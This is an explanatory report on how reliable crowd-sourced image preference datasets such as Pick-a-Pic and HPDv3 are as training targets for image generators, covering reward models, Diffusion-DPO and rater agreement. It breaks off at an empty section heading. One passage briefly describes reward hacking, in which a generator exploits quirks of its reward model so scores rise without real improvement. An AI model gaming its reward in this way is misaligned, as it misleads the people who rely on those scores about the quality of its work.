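# How Reliable Crowd Image Preferences Are as Training Targets for Image Generators

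## From a choice between two images to a training target

Text-to-image generators turn a written description, called the prompt, into a picture. Developers first train them on very large collections of captioned images, then often tune them on human preference data, which record which of two images someone preferred for the same prompt. The widely used public collections are Pick-a-Pic, ImageRewardDB, HPDv2 and HPDv3. The recorded choices serve as training targets, meaning that tuning adjusts the generator towards them as if they were the right answers. How reliable a choice is as a target depends on how carefully the person looked and whether other people would have chosen the same way. Engineers who test television pictures have worked on the same problem since the 1970s, in a field called perceptual quality assessment.

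In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) show the two images from a Pick-a-Pic record with the prompt "Dramatic image of the titanic sinking into a glass of water". The label marks the right-hand image as the winner. The researchers consider the left-hand image obviously better, both as a picture and as a match to the prompt, and attribute the label to human error.

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) describes the web application that collected these labels. A user types a prompt, the application shows two generated images, and the user picks one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again. Each choice adds the prompt, the two images and the label to the dataset as one preference pair. The label doesn't record why the user chose or how sure they were, so a choice made after a minute's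 hesitation is recorded the same way as an easy one.

### The reward model

To learn from preference pairs, a training procedure needs a rule that connects choices to numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, present as the standard starting point. It gives every image a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B),

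where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, and adding ten points to every score would change nothing.

The formula can also be inverted to turn a vote share into a score gap. Let the vote share p be the fraction of a stated population of raters (a rater is anyone who judges images) who would prefer the first image. The matching gap in scores is log(p / (1 − p)), so a vote share of 72% corresponds to a gap of 0.94. However, a single scale can't represent a split between two groups of raters. If half the raters always prefer A and the other half always prefer B, the model assigns a gap of zero, the same as for two images that nobody can tell apart.

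A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an image and returns such a score. Training adjusts the network to make this loss small, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser).

If the network already scores the recorded winner 2 points above the loser, the loss is 0.13 and the pair has little influence on the next adjustment. If the label were reversed, the loss would be 2.13 and the pair's influence would be about seven times as large. Wrong labels therefore have the most influence on pairs where the network correctly scored one image well above the other.

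With many votes on one pair, the average loss is lowest when sigmoid(r_A − r_B) equals the share of votes for A. If the pair has only one vote, the loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the gap widens in favor of the chosen image, whatever the true vote share. The network can approach realistic probabilities only because it is trained on many similar pairs whose labels differ.

Kirstain and colleagues trained their reward model, PickScore, by adjusting CLIP-H, an existing network that matches images to text. Training took under an hour on eight graphics processors. They count a tie as half a win for each image. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had raters rank four to nine images per prompt, then broke each ranking into pairs. Ranking is an efficient way to collect labels, since nine images yield up to 36 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, so one badly misplaced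 image can spoil as many as eight of them.

### Two routes into a generator

Most of these generators are diffusion models. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. Preference pairs can change the model's behaviour in two ways.

The first route uses the reward model to train the generator. The generator makes new images, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the generator to raise the scores. ReFL, from Xu and colleagues, is a simple example. Their generator removes noise in 40 steps. At a randomly chosen step from the 30th onwards, the procedure predicts the finished picture, scores it, and works out how each of the generator's parameters should change to raise the score. They chose late steps because all images score low before about step 15, and the scores separate good pictures from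 bad only after about step 30. Other methods use reinforcement learning, which treats each denoising step as an action and gives the score as a reward at the end.

Either way, the developer usually adds a penalty for drifting far from the original model, because the score is only a stand-in for human judgment. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking, in which optimization goes too far and the generator comes to exploit quirks of the reward model, so scores rise without any improvement in the pictures.

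Diffusion-DPO, short for direct preference optimization, does without the separate reward model and tunes the generator on the pairs themselves. The procedure adds random noise to both images of a pair. Two networks then predict that noise, the generator under training and a frozen copy of its original state. For the winning image, define

L_w = ½ (error of the tuned model)² − ½ (error of the frozen copy)²,

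and define L_l in the same way for the losing image. A negative value means that the tuned model has become better than the original at restoring that image. In the simplified form that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, give, the loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(−β (L_w − L_l)),

where β sets how strongly a given difference counts. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with improvement in denoising in place of a reward score. One pair pushes the model to restore the winner more accurately and the loser less accurately, which makes pictures like the winner more likely to come out of it. For the Titanic prompt, the push goes towards the image that Zhang and colleagues consider the worse one.

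The loss depends only on the difference between L_w and L_l, so it can fall even if the model gets worse at restoring the winners. Fu and colleagues tracked both quantities while tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open generator, and found that both tended to rise. The margin grew only because the model's restoration of the losers worsened faster than its restoration of the winners. Winners can also be poor targets because of their quality. *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) points out that the images in the main datasets typically come straight from a generator with no explicit quality control, so a winner may only be the better of two bad images.

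According to Liu and colleagues, the reward-model route needs more computation than Diffusion-DPO and invites reward hacking, while Diffusion-DPO depends more directly on good pairs. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a common way to combine the routes, in which a reward model trained on human choices labels new pairs at scale and a generator then trains on those labels. Any bias the reward model learned from its raters is consistently repeated across a large number of labels.

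### How perceptual quality assessment measures images

Perceptual quality assessment measures how good a picture or video looks to human viewers, for example after compression or a faulty transmission. Its basic measure is the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of raters' grades for an image on a fixed scale, often with five grades from bad to excellent. *Perceptual Video Quality Assessment* (Min, Duan et al., 2024) also describes a differential version, which averages the difference between each rater's grades for the undamaged original and the damaged copy. The subtraction removes much of the effect of content, so a dull scene does not count against the compression method.

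The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has maintained a rulebook for such tests since 1974. The 2023 edition, *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images*, includes three safeguards that apply before viewers' impressions become a published number.

The first safeguard is controlled viewing, in which the laboratory fixes the room lighting, the display's brightness and contrast, and the viewer's distance from the screen, and keeps each session under half an hour. The second is screening the raters, who take tests of visual acuity and colour vision before they start. Afterwards, a statistical check removes those whose grades stray too often and too erratically from everyone else's. Lastly, the rulebook requires every mean to appear with a 95% confidence interval, which extends on either side of the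 mean by 1.96 times the standard deviation of the grades, divided by the square root of the number of raters. If 15 raters, the usual minimum, give an average of 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the interval runs from 3.2 to 4.0.

A Pick-a-Pic user takes no eye test and votes in a web browser, on a display that nobody has checked. A single vote has no spread from which to calculate a confidence interval. Quality researchers also collect grades over the internet, so it would be unfair to compare Pick-a-Pic only with laboratory studies. Min and colleagues warn that online data may be poorer than laboratory data, and they recommend training steps and hidden attention checks to compensate. LIVE-VQC, a crowdsourced collection of 585 videos, still has far more judgments per item, with an average of 240 ratings per video.

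Unlike raters in a quality test, though, careful raters giving preferences can't be expected to converge on one answer. In a quality test, raters judge how degraded an image looks, often by comparing it with an intact original. Preference data record which image someone likes. A generated picture of the Titanic in a glass has no original, and a person who likes the blurrier version for its mood has made no mistake. Attention, eyesight and the display matter equally for both tasks.

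The wording of the task can affect whether people choose by personal preference or by stated criteria. Pick-a-Pic told users to click the image they personally preferred, while the instructions for ImageRewardDB named fidelity, harmlessness and the match between image and text. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) tested the effect of wording on 47 people who ranked pictures of faces, some by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". The attractiveness of the face influenced the rankings in both groups, but more in the group ranking by "aesthetic preference".

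### Four kinds of problem

A label error is a recorded choice that the same rater would not have made if attentive and viewing the images properly. The Titanic pair is the likely example, but label errors are hard to prove. Zhang and colleagues judged the pair without asking the user. Kirstain and colleagues stress that outsiders do not know what the author of a prompt had in mind, and the user may have wanted something that the right-hand image happened to supply. The only way to confirm the error would be to have the same user look at the pair again.

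Ambiguity is the disagreement that remains even when every rater is careful, because the images are close in quality or because different criteria favor different images. Zhang and colleagues showed 25 people of different ages and both genders another pair from Pick-a-Pic, for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration". Eighteen preferred the left-hand image and seven the right-hand one, but the dataset records the right-hand image as the winner. This can happen without any rater making a mistake, since at a vote share of 72% more than a quarter of single votes go to the less popular image. The problem arises when training treats the one recorded vote as settled.

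Shared bias is a tendency common to many raters. In the face study, half the pictures were photographs of real people, although the instructions described all of them as AI-generated. Mannering and colleagues compared the rankings of the real photographs alone, which they assumed were about equally faithful as images. Even when asked to rank by fidelity, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive above the other. Collecting more votes averages out random errors, but it does not remove a shared bias like this one and only makes the estimate of it more precise.

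Rater skew is a difference in make-up between the people who rated the images and the people whom the labels are supposed to represent. Pick-a-Pic found its users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit. Xu and colleagues hired raters through a professional annotation company, and most had at least a college-level education. Either group is skewed if a developer takes its labels for the taste of the general public, and more votes from the same group will not reduce the skew.

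More than one of the four can be present in a single label, and the label alone does not show which. They need different remedies. For example, dropping every pair on which raters disagree would remove some label errors, but it would also discard the ambiguous pairs and leave a shared bias in place.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which the same person, or another person from the same group, would give the same answer if shown the same pair. Validity is the degree to which the answer measures what the developer wants to know. Label error mainly lowers reliability. Shared bias lowers validity but can leave reliability very high. For example, raters who all favour attractive faces will agree with one another and with their own earlier answers, but those answers won't give the developer the measure of image fidelity they wanted.

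Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this point about language models in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass any test of consistency, yet is answering a different question from a rater who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". They also draw on survey research showing that people often give an answer without holding any opinion, or form a preference on the spot from whatever is salient. In one of their analyses, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. That figure comes from ratings of text on contested subjects, and the share for images may well be lower because, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, comparing two concrete outputs can be a more direct task. But image raters can also interpret the question differently, since "better" is no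 more precise for a picture than "helpful" is for a paragraph.

The validity of a preference click also depends on what it is used for. A click by the person who wrote the prompt is decent evidence of what that person wanted at that moment, but weaker evidence of how faithfully the image follows the prompt, which is what many developers need to improve. Kirstain and colleagues noticed this gap in their own reward model, PickScore, which often chose more attractive pictures than CLIP-H did without fine-tuning, sometimes at the expense of matching the prompt.

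## How the public datasets collect and check their labels

The four main public datasets are based on different questions put to different people, and mostly contain only one person's answer for each pair. Pick-a-Pic records the choices of people who wrote the prompts themselves. ImageRewardDB, HPDv2 and most of HPDv3 (HPD stands for Human Preference Dataset) contain judgments by annotators working from other people's prompts.

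| | Pick-a-Pic | ImageRewardDB | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Volunteer users of a web application | Annotators hired through a company | Annotators | Annotators; Midjourney users for one part |
| Instruction | Pick the image you prefer | Rank by fidelity, harmlessness and match to the text | Rank from best to worst | Pick the image you prefer, weighing detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities |
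| Interface | Two images, ties allowed | Four to nine images in five slots, ties allowed | Four images per training ranking, no ties in the data | Two images, no ties; one of four for Midjourney |
| People per label | One | One | One in training, ten in the test split | 9 to 19 for newly annotated pairs, one for the rest |
| Checks | Login, speed monitoring, bans, a cap on use | Entry test, inspectors, forced match between scores and ranking | Prompts cleaned with ChatGPT, repeated votes in the test split | Entry test, repeated votes, confidence filter |
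| Pairs | 583,747 for training (first version) | 136,892 | 645,090 for training | 1.17 million |
| Missing from the public data | Device, viewing distance, demographics of each user | Device, viewing distance, a second opinion | Device, viewing distance, a second opinion on training pairs | Device, viewing distance, which rater cast which vote |

Nobody analysing these four datasets can find out, even afterwards, which display a rater used or how far away they sat.

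### Choices made in a running session

When Kirstain and colleagues described Pick-a-Pic, 6,394 users had made 968,965 judgments in the application. Their experiments used an earlier, filtered version with 583,747 training pairs from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts, an average of about 133 pairs per user and 16 per prompt. *FestDPO* (2026), a paper on tuning generators that need only a few denoising steps, reports that Pick-a-Pic v2 has 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts.

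Kirstain and colleagues piloted three rating interfaces: four images with no tie option, two images with no tie option, and two images with a tie option. They kept the third because users were more engaged with it and raters agreed with each other more often.

The application replaces only the rejected image, so each winner carries over to the next pair, which tends to favor it over the new image. If new images are equally good on average and the user judges them consistently, either image is equally likely to win the first pair. The winner then beats a third image with probability 2/3, because each of the three is equally likely to be the best. After n images the probability is n/(n + 1), which reaches 91% after ten. Most labels in a long session therefore record an earlier winner winning again. If the user likes that image for some private reason, that reason affects many labels that look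 like separate judgments. The user has also seen the earlier winner before, so familiarity or boredom could affect the choice.

Long sessions also concentrate the data on a few subjects. The HPDv2 team found that 34.9% of the instances in Pick-a-Pic use prompts that occur more than 50 times. In a training set of 583,747 pairs, that would be about 204,000 pairs from at most 4,000 prompts, so roughly a tenth of the prompts, or fewer, would supply more than a third of the labels.

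Kirstain and colleagues allowed for this when they trained PickScore. They weighted each pair in inverse proportion to its prompt's frequency, so a prompt with 100 pairs had no more total influence than a prompt with one. The dataset itself doesn't include this weighting, so anyone who tunes a generator on the raw pairs has to apply it again. Because the weighting is per prompt, a user who makes many small edits to one prompt creates many prompts that each get full weight.

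*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same prompt often has more than 100 images in each of Pick-a-Pic, HPDv2 and ImageRewardDB. This fits Pick-a-Pic's design but is hard to reconcile with the four to nine images per prompt that ImageRewardDB's makers describe.

Most of the checks on Pick-a-Pic users guard against misuse. Users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account, and the team banned anyone who generated sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, ran several copies of the application at once, or judged images unreasonably fast. The team also limited each user to 1,000 interactions, a cap it raised from time to time, so that no one person could contribute too much. An inattentive user who clicked at a normal speed would have passed all of these checks. For attention, Kirstain and colleagues rely on motivation, since people who make pictures for their own use have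 a reason to pick the one they want. This argument is fair for the early choices in a session but weaker for later ones.

Pick-a-Pic keeps information that makes later auditing possible. The metadata of yuvalkirstain's *pickapic_v1*, the public copy of the first version, include each record's creation time. The *Dataset Card for Pick-a-Pic (v1)* also lists an anonymous user number and the number of examples for each prompt. An auditor can use these fields to see how quickly someone was clicking, or to remove one user's labels and train again.

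### Rankings by a single annotator

For ImageRewardDB, Xu and colleagues started with 10,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of real users' prompts and the images made from them. An annotator first graded every image from 1 to 7 for overall quality, match to the text and fidelity, and ticked boxes for problems such as malformed bodies. The annotator then sorted the images into five slots from best to worst, with at most two images per slot. Nine images therefore produced at least four ties, leaving at most 32 of the 36 possible pairs. After two months the team had valid annotations for 8,878 prompts, with about 15 pairs per prompt.

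The instructions for ImageRewardDB leave less room for personal taste than those for Pick-a-Pic. Fidelity and harmlessness usually count for more than how well an image matches the text, but an image with a clearly better match can still win if it is only slightly worse in the other respects. In borderline cases, annotators choose the images they would "prefer to receive from AI painters". A reward model trained on these labels learns the priorities set in the instructions as well as the annotators' taste.

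Annotators also received machine translations of the prompts into Chinese. The guide told them to look up unfamiliar words and artists' names, and allowed them to score an image without understanding every term. Translation errors may therefore have affected their judgments of how well an image matched its prompt, and a mistranslation that misled several annotators would have given them a shared bias.

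Xu and colleagues tested annotators before hiring them and rejected those whose answers agreed too little with the researchers' own and with the annotators' majority. Inspectors then double-checked every annotation and reassigned invalid ones. The software refused any ranking that contradicted the annotator's own grades, so the consistency between grades and rankings in the finished data isn't evidence that annotators were careful. The researchers acknowledge that only one person annotated each prompt, and suggest that several might give more consistent labels. Their test set comes from annotators who agreed more with the researchers, which probably makes it cleaner than the training data but also closer to the researchers' taste.

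HPDv2 applies the same idea on a larger scale. Its training split consists of 107,515 rankings of four images, each by one rater. Each ranking yields six pairs, which accounts for all 645,090 training pairs. No pairs were therefore dropped as ties, so the data records a winner even where the rater saw no difference between two images. As in ImageRewardDB, the pairs from one ranking are not independent votes.

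Careless judgments can be harder to detect in a ranking than in separate votes on each pair. Four images form six pairs, so the votes can come out in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but only 24 of these fit a ranking. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A check for cycles would catch someone voting at random 62.5% of the time, but it would never catch someone ranking at random, because any ranking gives six consistent labels.

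The figure most often quoted for HPDv2 is about 798,000 choices. Subtracting the training pairs leaves about 153,000 choices for the test split. Ten people judged each item in that split, so these choices cover only about 15,300 different pairs, or some 2% of the distinct pairs in the dataset. When Ma and colleagues compare datasets, they list HPDv2 with "10 persons" per image without mentioning that this applies only to the test split. *FestDPO* gives 434,000 as the number of image pairs, but it must be the number of images, because the training rankings alone contain 107,515 × 4 = 430,060 images.

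These datasets use the word "expert" loosely. The comparison table published with HPDv2 lists its raters as "Expert", while the accompanying text calls them average annotators. Xu and colleagues call their hired annotators experts. Kirstain and colleagues compared PickScore with "human experts" who were friends and colleagues of the research team. HPDv3's "specialist annotators" included students, freelancers, teachers and engineers as well as artists. The label is therefore very weak evidence of a rater's skill at judging pictures, and the entry test or selection procedure, where there was one, is better evidence.

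### Nine to nineteen votes per pair

HPDv3 is the only one of the four with repeated votes on a large share of its training pairs. Ma and colleagues kept the prompts of HPDv2 and added images from newer generators. They also added 57,759 photographs, chosen with an automatic aesthetic scorer that they had retrained because the existing version was strongly biased toward oil paintings. A captioning model described each photograph, and generators then made competing images from the caption. The photograph has an advantage in these pairs because the prompt describes it.

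To take part, an annotator had to agree with professional artists' labels on at least 16 of 20 pairs. The on-screen instruction told annotators to consider "detail finesse", artistry, aesthetics and other dimensions together before choosing. It also told them not to consider only the match between text and image, and to ignore image size. Ma and colleagues' summary lists the match to the prompt as the first of three criteria, which gives it more prominence than the on-screen instruction did.

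The figures on annotator agreement seem contradictory at first. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, and Ma and colleagues report an agreement threshold of 90%. They trained their reward model, HPSv3, only on pairs with a confidence above 95%. Yet agreement among annotators, which they call "convergence", averages 76.5%. If a pair was accepted only when at least 90% of its voters agreed, average agreement on accepted pairs would be at least 90%.

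The data format that Ma and colleagues published suggests an explanation. Their sample record shows 12 votes for one image and 7 for the other, a 63% majority, with a confidence of 0.9999907. They explain that the confidence depends on the annotators' capabilities and is independent of the vote split. The training settings apply the 95% threshold to this confidence score, and the 90% threshold probably applies to it too. The number of votes may vary because the team kept adding annotators until the score was high enough, although Ma and colleagues do not describe such a rule.

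They do not give the formula for the score either, but a standard calculation shows how a modest majority can produce near certainty. Assume that one image is truly better and that each annotator independently identifies it with probability 0.7. In a 12 to 7 vote, seven votes on each side cancel, and the remaining five give the winner odds of (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1. That is a confidence of 98.6%, although more than a third of the annotators disagreed. To reach 0.9999907 in this way, every annotator would have to be right 91% of the time, and annotators that accurate would split 12 to 7 or worse only about once in a thousand pairs. The real formula presumably gives some annotators much more weight than others.

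Either way, a score of this kind counts the seven dissenting votes as mistakes. That may be right for a label error, but if the pair is ambiguous, those seven people simply preferred the other image. The 95% filter therefore does not restrict training to pairs on which people agree, and a confidence of 0.99 does not mean that 99% of voters chose the same image. The vote counts are more useful. A 12 to 7 split corresponds to a Bradley-Terry gap of log(12/7) = 0.54, a mild preference. HPSv3 partly allows for unreliable labels by predicting a spread as well as a score for each image, but its loss still takes into account only which image won.

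Two other sample records, from the supplement to the HPSv3 paper, raise doubts about the documentation. In one, 18 of 19 annotators chose the same image, yet the confidence is 0.95, lower than for the 12 to 7 split. The fastest votes took 0.9 and 1.3 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read a prompt and look at two pictures. Both records describe annotators as having correctly or incorrectly "identified" an image as synthetic, although the task was to choose the preferred image. The wording may be left over from another project, but if some annotators did judge whether images were synthetic, their votes don't measure preference.

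Much of HPDv3 never went through this procedure. Of its 1,088,274 images, 331,955 come from the commercial generator Midjourney and 327,763 from HPDv2, together 61%. The pairs from both sources have no vote counts or confidence scores. Ma and colleagues collected the Midjourney labels from users' own selections on the chat platform Discord. Midjourney shows four images for a prompt and the user selects one, so a selection can give three pairs with the same winner but doesn't rank the other three images. These labels resemble Pick-a-Pic's more than those in the rest of HPDv3, because each comes from a single user who wanted the picture.

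For the HPDv2 part, the team trained a filtering model on a hand-picked "golden" set, used it to select pairs, and sampled 250,000 of those for training. Such filters usually favor pairs whose label matches their own prediction. If this one did, it will have removed honest minority choices along with some label errors.

The full training mix for HPSv3 has about 1.52 million pairs:

| Source | Pairs | People per label |
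|---|---|---|
| Newly annotated HPDv3 pairs | 652,000 | 9 to 19 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 350,000 | 1 |
| HPDv2, after filtering | 250,000 | 1 |
| Midjourney selections | 150,000 | 1 |
| ImageRewardDB | 120,000 | 1 |

So 57% of the pairs behind a reward model known for its many votes per pair have a label from a single person.

### Newer collections and current use

MHP, a 2024 dataset collected to train the reward model MPS, is similar in size to HPDv2. Ma and colleagues report that annotators made all of its 918,000 choices, which cover 608,000 images. They don't say how many people judged each image.

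More recent public sets tend to collect more opinions on each item. *Beyond Image Preferences*, from the company Rapidata, describes 1.5 million annotations from 152,684 people, with at least 20 ratings of each image for style, coherence and match to the prompt. Averaging those ratings gives each image something close to a mean opinion score, with enough ratings to calculate a confidence interval. However, each person contributed only about ten annotations on average, which leaves little evidence of how reliable any one person is.

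*DyCoRM* (2026) introduces DyCoDataset-20K, with 23,378 pairs over 4,876 prompts. Annotators first choose criteria suited to the prompt, about four per pair, then compare the images on each criterion and overall, with ties allowed. The team keeps a label only if more than 70% of the annotators agree on it, so the dataset understates how often careful people differ. It is also much smaller than Pick-a-Pic. *PosterReward* (2026), on judging graphic design, collects preference labels from AI models instead of people, citing the time that human annotation takes.

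The older datasets remain in use. *Seeing Through Preferences* (November 2026) describes Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and HPD as the "primary source of supervision" for aligning image generators with preferences. Researchers still tune generators directly on Pick-a-Pic. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) trains on the first version of the dataset, and *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* uses human labels from the second.

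ImageRewardDB and HPDv2 now have their influence largely through reward models trained on them. HPSv3 was trained on most of ImageRewardDB and a large part of HPDv2. Developers also use HPSv2, a reward model trained on HPDv2, to label new pairs, as they do with PickScore. HPDv3 itself is used in current training software. For example, OpenDILab's *lightrft.datasets.hpdv3* prepares its records for training reward models that output their judgments as text.

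The images in the older datasets are more outdated than the labels. Pick-a-Pic's images come from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL, and HPDv2 covers generators only up to Stable Diffusion 2.0. HPDv3 includes newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) took image pairs from two more recent public datasets, Open-image-preferences and one by Rapidata, which include images from FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and DALL-E 3. Choices between two images with obvious defects may be of little use for judging the finer differences between images from a current generator.

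Even recent papers confuse one version with another. *Towards General Preference Alignment* describes "HPS v2" as 98,000 images with 25,205 annotations from a Discord community. Those figures match HPDv1, the much smaller predecessor of HPDv2. HPDv1's labels came from users choosing among their own images. A reader who relied on this description would be wrong about HPDv2's raters, interface and size.

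## How often people agree, and how accurate a predictor can be

Researchers usually judge preference data by how often raters agree with one another and how often a reward model picks the same image as a rater. Disagreement among raters limits how often the model can match them, because even a perfect model can't reliably predict a vote that could easily have gone the other way.

On a pair with vote share p, two randomly chosen raters both pick the first image with probability p², and both pick the other one with probability (1 − p)². The agreement rate on the pair is therefore

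a = p² + (1 − p)².

Agreement is 100% if everyone prefers the same image and 50%, the minimum, if raters split evenly. An 80% majority gives 68% agreement, and the 72% majority for the picture of the girl who used to be a cat gives 60%.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people tossing coins would agree on half of all pairs, so many studies use measures that count only the agreement beyond chance. Cohen's kappa does this for two raters:

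κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each chose at random but kept the same proportion of each answer. Suppose two raters give the same answer on 76 of 100 pairs. If each picked the left image 50 times, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.26 / 0.50 = 0.52. If each picked the left image 80 times, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% and kappa is only 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.25. Fleiss' kappa extends this measure to three or more raters.

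Krippendorff's alpha also works for grades on a scale and for data with missing answers. It equals 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the average squared difference between two grades of the same image and D_e is the average squared difference between any two grades in the data. If two raters grade three images (5, 4), (3, 3) and (1, 2), D_o is 0.67, D_e is 4 and alpha is 0.83. If the grades are (5, 4), (4, 5) and (4, 4), D_o is still 0.67, but D_e falls to 0.53 and alpha to −0.25. Alpha can therefore be low because all the images are about equally good.

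In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023) asked crowd workers to grade 200 images, half generated and half real. With general wording, agreement (alpha) was 0.18 for fidelity and 0.07 for the match to the caption. More specific questions and labels raised it to 0.39 and 0.26. The team then hired only workers with the "Masters" status that Amazon's crowdsourcing platform gives to good performers. These workers reached 0.41 and 0.48 on everyday captions, but only 0.13 and 0.19 on DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts with rare words and misspellings. Low agreement is therefore weak evidence of careless raters, since the same kind of worker produced both results. None of the 20 papers with human evaluations in the team's survey reported an agreement figure.

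### Why the published figures are not interchangeable

*Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) reports three correct but very different measures of agreement for the same votes. Three annotators each compared 400 pairs of images from differently tuned versions of one generator, with ties allowed. When two annotators both chose an image, they agreed 83.8% of the time. Agreement was 75.6% when ties were counted as a third answer. Fleiss' kappa was 0.49.

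Part of the difference arises because some annotators declared ties more often than others. The published counts imply that one declared 48 ties, another 27 and the third 7. Kappa also depends on how the researchers code the answers. They recorded which version of the generator won, and because all three annotators favoured the same version, chance agreement rose to about 52%. If the researchers had instead labelled the two images in each pair A and B at random, the same answers would have given chance agreement of about 44% and a kappa of about 0.57.

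Some studies report how often all annotators agreed, rather than how often any two did. In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), three annotators were unanimous on 73.8% of 160 image pairs. In a two-to-one vote, one of the three possible pairs of annotators still agrees, so any two annotators agreed about 82% of the time on average. That is higher than the 75.6% in the other study, even though the unanimity rate is lower.

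The same problem affects the main datasets. Ma and colleagues compare HPDv3's "convergence" of 76.5% with 59.9% for HPDv2, and take the difference as proof of better annotation. But *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reported that two annotators agreed on 78.1% of HPDv2's test comparisons. Only the test split has repeated votes, so both HPDv2 figures should describe the same votes. Since the figures differ, convergence can't be ordinary agreement. It may be agreement rescaled so that chance counts as zero. On that scale, 78.1% would become 56%, which is near 59.9%, and HPDv3's 76.5% would correspond to ordinary agreement of 88%. Even then, the increase might come from easier pairs, because HPDv3 covers a wider range of image quality.

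Xu and colleagues measured agreement on 778 pairs from 40 prompts:

| | With a researcher | With an annotator | With the annotators' majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 71.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Annotator | 65.3% | 65.3% | 53.9% |
| ImageReward (their reward model) | 64.5% | 65.3% | 70.5% |
| CLIP score | 57.8% | 54.3% | 54.4% |

The researchers agreed with one another more than the annotators did, perhaps because they had written the criteria. Single annotators matched the majority only 53.9% of the time, which is oddly low. If a share p of annotators prefers one image, two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². One annotator matches the majority with a probability equal to the larger of p and 1 − p, which is never below that. Annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time, so they should match the majority at least that often if the votes came from the same annotators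 on the same pairs. Tied votes could explain the low figure if Xu and colleagues counted them as disagreement. Wu and colleagues repeat the 53.9% without comment as the accuracy of a single human against an average of humans.

### Agreement between similar generators

The 78.1% for HPDv2 is an average over easy and hard comparisons. The test split contains images from nine generators, and Wu and colleagues give the agreement for each pairing. When Stable Diffusion 2.0 was compared with much weaker models, agreement was 93.1% for GLIDE and 90.6% for LAFITE. It fell to 65.2% when Stable Diffusion 2.0 was compared with its predecessor, version 1.4. The lowest figure, 61.6%, was for two weak generators, FuseDream and VQGAN+CLIP, so low agreement is not limited to high-quality images.

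CogView2, DALL·E 2 and the two versions of Stable Diffusion are the strongest of the nine generators by Wu and colleagues' scores. Agreement averages 65% across the six pairings of these four. HPDv2's training split contains only images from these four generators and some real photographs, so 65% is a better guess than 78% for agreement on its labels, though nobody can measure that directly because each label comes from a single vote.

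The Bradley-Terry model explains the pattern. When two images' scores differ by 3, the higher-scoring image gets 95% of votes and agreement is 91%. Agreement falls to 79% for a gap of 2, 61% for a gap of 1, and 50% for equal scores. As generators become equally good on average, large gaps become rarer and average agreement falls. It needn't fall to 50%, because two equally good generators can still produce a good and a bad image for the same prompt. But if both rarely produce bad images, the remaining gaps also shrink.

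Comparisons between current generators range from easy to hard. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators graded 18 generators from 1 to 10. GPT Image 2 averaged 9.10 and GLM Image averaged 2.40, so raters would probably agree on most pairs of images from those two. Nano Banana 2.0 and Nano Banana Pro averaged 8.71 and 8.63, so preferences between their images are probably much less consistent.

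The 2026 agreement figures mostly come from other kinds of comparison. The 83.8% above comes from comparing a generator with a version tuned on counting and positioning shapes, and a fifth of the prompts tested those skills. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) asked annotators only which of two images matched the prompt, and one image in each pair was wrong by design. Kappa between individual annotators still ranged from 0.405 to 0.874, with a mean of 0.681. This kappa was weighted to penalize cases where two annotators chose opposite images more than cases where one chose an image and the other chose a tie, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.49 above.

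Human agreement is higher on MMRB2, a recent benchmark for reward models. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) reports that the best AI judges score 10 to 25 points below human agreement. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports a score of 75.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the text-to-image part, which suggests that human agreement there is at least 85%.

A benchmark can show high agreement because of how its pairs were selected. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026), which covers image editing, keeps a pair only if all five annotators agree. A pair where 80% of people prefer the same image passes this filter about a third of the time, and a pair where people are evenly split passes 6% of the time. The remaining pairs are much easier to judge than the ones a generator produces during tuning.

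### Deriving the accuracy ceiling

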